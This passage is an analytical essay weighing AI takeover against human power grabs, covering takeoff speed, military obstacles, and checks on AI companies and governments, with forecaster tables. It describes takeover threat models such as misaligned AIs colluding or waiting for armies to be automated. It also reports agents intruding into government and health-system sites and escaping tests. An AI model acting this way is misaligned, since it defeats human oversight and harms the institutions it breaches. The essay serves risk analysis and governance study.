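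Keeping several companies at the same level would reduce the danger of one company ruling everyone, but Cotra notes that a tighter race leaves less time for alignment. Parity would therefore make AI takeover more likely, both in absolute terms and relative to human power grabs.

Davidson gave 80,000 Hours another reason to expect competition to protect people better from power grabs than from AI takeover. If one company's leader builds a secret loyalty into its AI, a rival's AI probably doesn't share that loyalty and would refuse to help. But if one company accidentally builds misaligned AI, others using similar methods have probably done the same, and these systems could cooperate. Cotra describes an extreme case in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries cooperate against both governments.

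A commenter on Cotra's essay thought the government would more likely take partial or full control of the leading company. The executive branch could then decide what the best AI was used for and who could use it. A large lead would still concentrate power, but that power would go to a head of government who already commanded the military.

A fast takeoff could also turn control of one country into control of the world. Davidson cites the researcher Carl Shulman's comparison with the British Empire, which went from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The United States already produces about 25%, and would reach about 74% if its output grew as much relative to everyone else's. Britain's gain took four centuries, so the comparison matters only if AI makes economic growth far faster than it has ever been.

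### Factories, supply chains and armies

Jake Steckler, who once commanded a military company with about $400 million worth of equipment, thinks people underestimate how hard it would be for AI to seize a country by force. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) lists three ways AI could do it: capturing existing weapons, building its own, or persuading or frightening armed forces into standing down.

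The US military has more than two million troops. People operate most of its weapons, which sit in secure places with no internet connection. Steckler says AI agents could have disabled almost none of his own company's equipment, even if they controlled the internet and the power grid. People have to switch on or launch today's drones. The military also changes slowly, even when better tools are available. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the nuclear command system used floppy disks until 2019.

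Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but he thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them. This reasoning may commit the multiple-stage fallacy.

The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh makes a related objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026). Kaveh argues that the physical world isn't like chess, where we can be sure that a much better player will win even if we don't know how. In Kaveh's view, even a superintelligence would need a long time to move enough material across the globe to build a civilisation of machines, and it couldn't prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without anyone noticing.

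Kaveh argues against scenarios such as *AI 2027*, in which AI exterminates humanity by 2030. The objection is much weaker against AI takeover in general, because an AI that left people alive and working wouldn't need to replace every mine, port and truck.

These limits do the most to prevent an AI takeover if takeoff is fast. If superintelligence arrived in two years, most weapons would still need human crews. If it took twenty years, armies might be automated by then. Cotra expects competition between countries to push them to automate, and a misaligned AI could wait for that to happen. Steckler expects people to become more alert to AI risks during that time, but this would help only if they found out that the AI was misaligned.

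A head of state doesn't have to build or steal an arsenal. Davidson points out that people have formal powers that AI lacks, such as setting up organisations and buying military equipment, so AI systems without human allies would find it much harder to get robots into an army with poor safeguards. AI systems also can't legally become president, so an executive coup is at most an intermediate step for them.

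Slow automation would also restrain a president who needs soldiers' cooperation for a coup, but not an autocrat whose army already obeys him. A company's chief executive has no army and would face many of the same physical obstacles as a misaligned AI, though he could sign contracts and hire people.

So physical limits probably lower the ratio of AI takeover to power grabs. The middle forecaster from the earlier tables gives AI takeover a 15% chance and a power grab 16%. Suppose physical limits halved both her chance of takeover when alignment fails and the 8 points that nonplus gives to company leaders acting alone. Takeover would then fall to 7.5% and power grabs to about 13%, lowering her ratio from 0.9 to 0.6. Halving the chance of takeover may be too large a cut, though, because a misaligned AI could use a president's army while he still thought he was in charge.

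### Combining speed with the difficulty of alignment

Takeoff speed can change every number in the ratio formula. In the table below, which uses guesses to separate these effects, a fast takeoff raises the chance of AI takeover from 50% to 80% if alignment fails, and the chance of a power grab from 15% to 35% if alignment succeeds. Its effect on the chance of solving alignment depends on how hard the problem is.

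| Alignment | Takeoff | Chance of solving it | AI takeover | Power grab | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Slow | 95% | 2.5% | 14% | 0.18 |
| Easy | Fast | 95% | 4% | 33% | 0.12 |
| Hard, but time helps | Slow | 40% | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| Hard, but time helps | Fast | 10% | 72% | 3.5% | 21 |
| Nearly impossible | Slow | 5% | 48% | 0.8% | 63 |
| Nearly impossible | Fast | 5% | 76% | 1.8% | 43 |

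With these numbers, a fast takeoff raises the ratio only when researchers could have used the extra time from a slower one to solve alignment. When alignment is easy, speed mainly gives the leader more power over everyone else, so the ratio falls. It also falls when alignment is nearly impossible, because extra time wouldn't have helped much.

The result for nearly impossible alignment is sensitive to whether dictators can sometimes keep control with imperfectly aligned AI. If they can, under the same rough guess as before, a fast takeoff raises the ratio in that case from about 6 to about 9. When alignment is hard but time helps, the ratio still rises, from about 3 to about 7.

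The result for easy alignment depends on power grabs being less likely in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If gradual entrenchment raised the chance of a power grab in a slow takeoff to the same 35% as in a fast one, the ratio would be about 0.08 in a slow takeoff and 0.12 in a fast one. So if rulers would use a slow takeoff to automate their armies, it may not protect against dictatorship, even if it gives researchers more time to solve alignment.

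## Checks on AI companies and heads of government

A slow takeoff gives people time to stop a ruler from automating his army, but only if some of them can still refuse to cooperate. Today a great many can, because large projects need so many workers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. Whoever runs something that large has to convince most of those people that it's good, or at least acceptable. Hadshar said in her 80,000 Hours interview that this limits how crazy a project can be.

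### Who can refuse

On AXRP, Davidson gave the example of a military government in Ghana that had the guns but still failed. So many parts of society disliked how the soldiers governed that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic government. The soldiers had needed other people to keep the country running, which a ruler with capable enough AI might not.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from the implicit pressure on institutions that comes from needing people. A government that depends on income tax benefits from healthy, educated workers, whatever its constitution requires. Hadshar compares the loss of that pressure to the "resource curse", in which states that depend on oil or diamonds often treat their people badly. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. Perhaps its institutions were strong enough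 before the oil money arrived, which would be encouraging for other democracies. But by Hadshar's rough figures, oil supplies only about 30% of Norway's state revenue, compared with 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. If the percentage is what matters, a democracy that got nearly all its revenue from AI would be in danger. There are too few of these countries to tell which explanation is right.

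| Who can block a power grab | Why it works now | What changes as AI replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers, police and officials | They can refuse, delay or talk to journalists | Little remains if the machines obey one person |
| Workers | Strikes cost the government money | Nothing remains once the economy runs without them |
| Voters | They can remove a leader, and cancelling an election would hurt the economy | Elections may continue, but cancelling one costs less |
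| Courts and legislatures | Officials carry out their decisions | It depends on whom the new officials obey |
| Company boards | They can dismiss a chief executive | Boards keep this power, if they can find out what he is doing |
| Rival companies and countries | They can compete, expose and resist | They remain a check while nobody gets far ahead |

Courts would probably remain a check for longer than strikes, but they have no troops to enforce their rulings. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president demands AI throughout the executive branch that puts his directives first. Some officials resign in protest, he replaces staff with AI, and judges, under pressure, allow it. Mass resignations would slow a president down today, but in this scenario they make it easier for him to replace staff, because he has fewer people to fire.

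Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers don't stage coups, since they make all the weapons. Davidson answered that manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons, and the military teaches soldiers to be loyal to the law. Several manufacturers would also have to conspire. AI could weaken both obstacles, because one company might supply both the weapons and the AI that operates them, and only one to three companies might have AI good enough to do this.

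Every check on power also depends on someone finding out what is happening. Hadshar expects judges and journalists to need AI just to keep up with events, and the companies they are supposed to watch may have built that AI. It may also be hard to learn who has the best models, or to tell an ordinary corrupt deal from one that permanently shuts everyone else out. She would like legislatures, courts and investigative reporters to have access to the best systems.

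She sees some hope if AI takes over office work before manual work. Human labour could then become more valuable for a while before it loses its value, and people could use that period of extra bargaining power to strengthen their institutions.

Hadshar has discussed checks and balances on Forethought's podcast with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Their published work differs mostly in emphasis. Ammann and her colleagues stress pressures that nobody directs. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers have a reason to lobby against laws protecting those workers, and the more they succeed, the more money they have for lobbying. Checks designed only to stop people from plotting to seize power would miss this lobbying. Hadshar puts more weight on people who deliberately seek power, but thinks undirected pressures are likely to matter too.

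### The record in late 2026

Anthropic has had to publish its governance rules because it is selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects a majority of the board and can remove those directors. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, so public shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control lasts until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days.

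A chief executive who started giving sinister orders would therefore face a board mostly chosen by people he doesn't control. Such a board is a check on one person, but a weaker one on the founders as a group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees would presumably refuse to help with a coup, so their vote is a safeguard for now. If AI reduced the staff to a few dozen people, the founders might win them over much more easily.

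OpenAI's recent changes mostly address risks from the AI itself. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The review before staff use could also hinder an executive who wanted a private model for a power grab, but probably not if the reviewers answer to him. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned management about inadequate monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack and were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. OpenAI has tightened its rules since then, but the episode shows that an internal warning can achieve little when managers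 are in a hurry.

On September 29, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen, it encourages internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish anyone. The audits could be useful at a company with an independent board, but a chief executive who controls the board would in effect receive the audit of his own conduct.

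The US government has used much stronger powers. A June executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that after the order, on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until July 1. It also reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It calls this a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

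Thirty days of early access would give a president little advantage. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, AI that is a month newer has a horizon only about 1.2 times as long. The power to take a model away from everyone else matters more, especially when nobody outside the government knows the rules. But control over releases doesn't cover what a company does with a model before release, when an executive would plant a secret loyalty.

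Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its cash at $131 billion. At that pace, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or less than 2% of the cash. Losing the European market would hurt more, but someone about to take over a country wouldn't care much about either. The most useful power may be inspection, because no American president can call off the inspectors. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers the tests in which agents escaped, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent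 hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), so the inspection power might not reach far enough.

| Measure | Restrains the AI? | Restrains the company's leader? | Restrains the head of government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust and founder share | Only through the directors' decisions | Yes, if he acts alone | No |
| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | Yes | Only if reviewers are independent of him | No |
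| September commitment | A little | Only as far as his board does | No |
| US framework and export controls | Somewhat, before release | Yes | No, and they add to his power |
| EU enforcement | Somewhat | Yes, mainly through inspection and market access | Not in the United States |

The last column is the most worrying because none of these five measures limits what an American president may do with AI, although the courts, Congress and elections still restrain him.

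### Companies against their own government

Davidson said on AXRP that in practice there aren't many effective checks on the chief executives of AI companies. nonplus thinks a company trying to seize power would have to get past its own government. Of the 23 percentage points nonplus gives to rule by fewer than 25 people, about 8 are for routes that involve only a company leader. These views are compatible, because a chief executive may face little resistance inside his company and a great deal outside it. The June withdrawal showed that officials can quickly take a leading company's best products off the market.

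That was an easy case, however, because everybody knew the models existed and Anthropic couldn't have resisted. nonplus assumes that a government can see a company becoming too powerful, but governments may not see much. According to Görgen, OpenAI's agents accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the US securities regulator in the middle of the year, and OpenAI didn't notice. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, discovered the intrusions. OpenAI also learned in August that an agent had broken into the portal of Australia's public health system, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, when it sent a message to a public mailbox. A company trying to hide something would be harder to catch. It would also be harder to confront if, as Cotra expects, the government depended on AI for its own defence.

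The government's advantage over companies is also dangerous. A president who can withdraw a company's models for security reasons can threaten to do so when the company refuses to build robots that obey him personally. Davidson thinks even several competing companies could be in a weak position if the executive branch demanded AI without safeguards.

How much state control helps depends on how it changes the two kinds of power grab. Of nonplus's 23%, 8 points come from company leaders acting alone. If state control halved those 8 points but raised the other 15 by more than about a quarter, the total would go up. This comparison is rough because the 15 points include an autocracy overtaking the democracies, which American oversight of American companies might even make less likely. Still, state control could easily raise the total.

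Hadshar doesn't think there is a robust answer to whether companies or governments deserve more trust. Some people would rather have Google than the US government as world dictator because they expect Google to be more competent. Others prefer the government because it represents people and has better checks on its power. It would be better to avoid having to choose between them.

### Remedies that help with both risks, and some that don't

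| Remedy | AI takeover | Power grab by a company | Power grab by a head of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden loyalties and aims | Less likely | Less likely | Usually less likely |
| Openness about what AI can do and who uses it | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely, if it covers the government |
| Several suppliers that check one another | Perhaps less likely | Less likely | Less likely, unless he controls them all |
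| AI that follows the law | Little change | Less likely | Less likely while courts are independent |
| State control over companies | Perhaps less likely | Less likely | More likely |
| One central project | Perhaps less likely | Depends on who runs it | More likely |

Audits should reduce both risks, but Hadshar mentions an exception. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to shut down its systems if a president misused them, and an audit would expose it. This doesn't seem like a good reason to stop auditing, because a company planning its own coup would find the same hidden switch very useful.

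Audits also work better if the people being audited can't see the test in advance. Davidson suggests separating the staff who train a model's character from those who test it, so the first group can't teach the model to pass. Forethought recommends security strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering. Monitoring large uses of computing power could catch both an AI running unauthorised copies of itself and an executive using approved copies to plan a coup. The monitoring needs to cover government computers as well, or rulers will mostly use it to see what companies are doing.

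Using AI from several companies provides a check against hidden loyalties even if no one finds them. In Davidson's example, one company's AI controls a military robot and another company's AI can shut it down. This helps less against misalignment, which the two systems may share, or against a president who openly demands obedience from both companies.

Hadshar favors AI that follows the law, especially in government. Filan worried that it might follow the law too strictly, since the American colonies broke British law when they declared independence, and an army of AI systems could stop a similar break today. Davidson replied that anyone who automates an army builds in some way of handling such cases, whether or not they think about it. He suggested having AI predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were trying to be reasonable, which would give some protection against judges who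 joined a coup.

Merging the leading AI projects poses the hardest trade-off. A single developer with no competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, which could make AI takeover less likely. But Hadshar thinks an American project modelled on the Manhattan Project would probably be bad, because no other country or company could check it. An international project would be less one-sided, but its designers would have to invent a very powerful institution and get it right. She and MacAskill favour a model based on Intelsat, the organisation that managed the global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several private companies. This arrangement might not survive a large intelligence explosion, because one company could get far ahead of the others.

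Davidson is less opposed to merging AI projects. He thinks current safeguards are so poor that a central project carefully designed to prevent coups could be an improvement, although he thinks regulating several projects would be better still. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless they need to centralise it to reduce other risks. Someone pessimistic about alignment could read that exception very broadly.

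Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Safeguards that no single person can switch off are therefore especially valuable. Forethought also argues that powerful people all have a reason to support strong protections now if they don't know which of them would win a struggle for control. This argument weakens once someone is clearly ahead.

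### How checks change each camp's ratio

The effect of checks on the takeover-to-grab ratio is easiest to see under the rough guess used earlier, that people are equally likely to grab power in every future where AI doesn't take over. Then, with g as the chance of a power grab in those futures:

P(power grab) = g × [1 − P(AI takeover)]

The table uses three values for g: 10% if checks are strong, nonplus's 23%, and 50% if checks are weak. For now, it assumes that checks on people don't affect AI takeover. The first forecaster is new, and her 95% is closer to MIRI's position.

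| Forecaster | AI takeover | Ratio, strong checks | Ratio, g of 23% | Ratio, weak checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain pessimist | 95% | 190 | 83 | 38 |
| Pessimist | 76% | 32 | 14 | 6 |
| Middle | 15% | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Optimist | 3% | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Moving from strong to weak checks divides every ratio by five, but only the middle forecaster changes her mind about which danger is more likely. Her probability of a power grab rises from 8.5% to 42.5%. The near-certain pessimist's rises only from 0.5% to 2.5%, because she gives humans just a 5% chance of remaining in charge. She can agree entirely with Hadshar about courts, strikes and boards and still consider the subject a side issue.

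Some checks do affect AI takeover, and the ratio can understate how useful they are. Suppose audits and openness halve the middle forecaster's probability of AI takeover to 7.5%, and also halve g. Her probability of a power grab then falls from about 20% to 11%. Both dangers are roughly half as likely, but her ratio falls only from 0.8 to 0.7.

The camps can agree about the effects of centralising AI development and still disagree about whether to do it. Suppose a merger raises the chance of solving alignment by ten percentage points, but also raises g from 23% to 35% because fewer people could object. The pessimist's chance of either disaster falls from about 82% to 79%, so she might support the merger. The middle forecaster's chance rises from about 35% to 42%, so she should oppose it unless she thinks AI takeover would be much worse than a human power grab.

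The worldwide ban on superintelligence that Bensinger and colleagues want could lower a pessimist's ratio much more than any check on leaders. But to enforce it, governments would need the power to inspect and shut down computing centres, and somebody would have to make sure they used that power only to enforce the ban.
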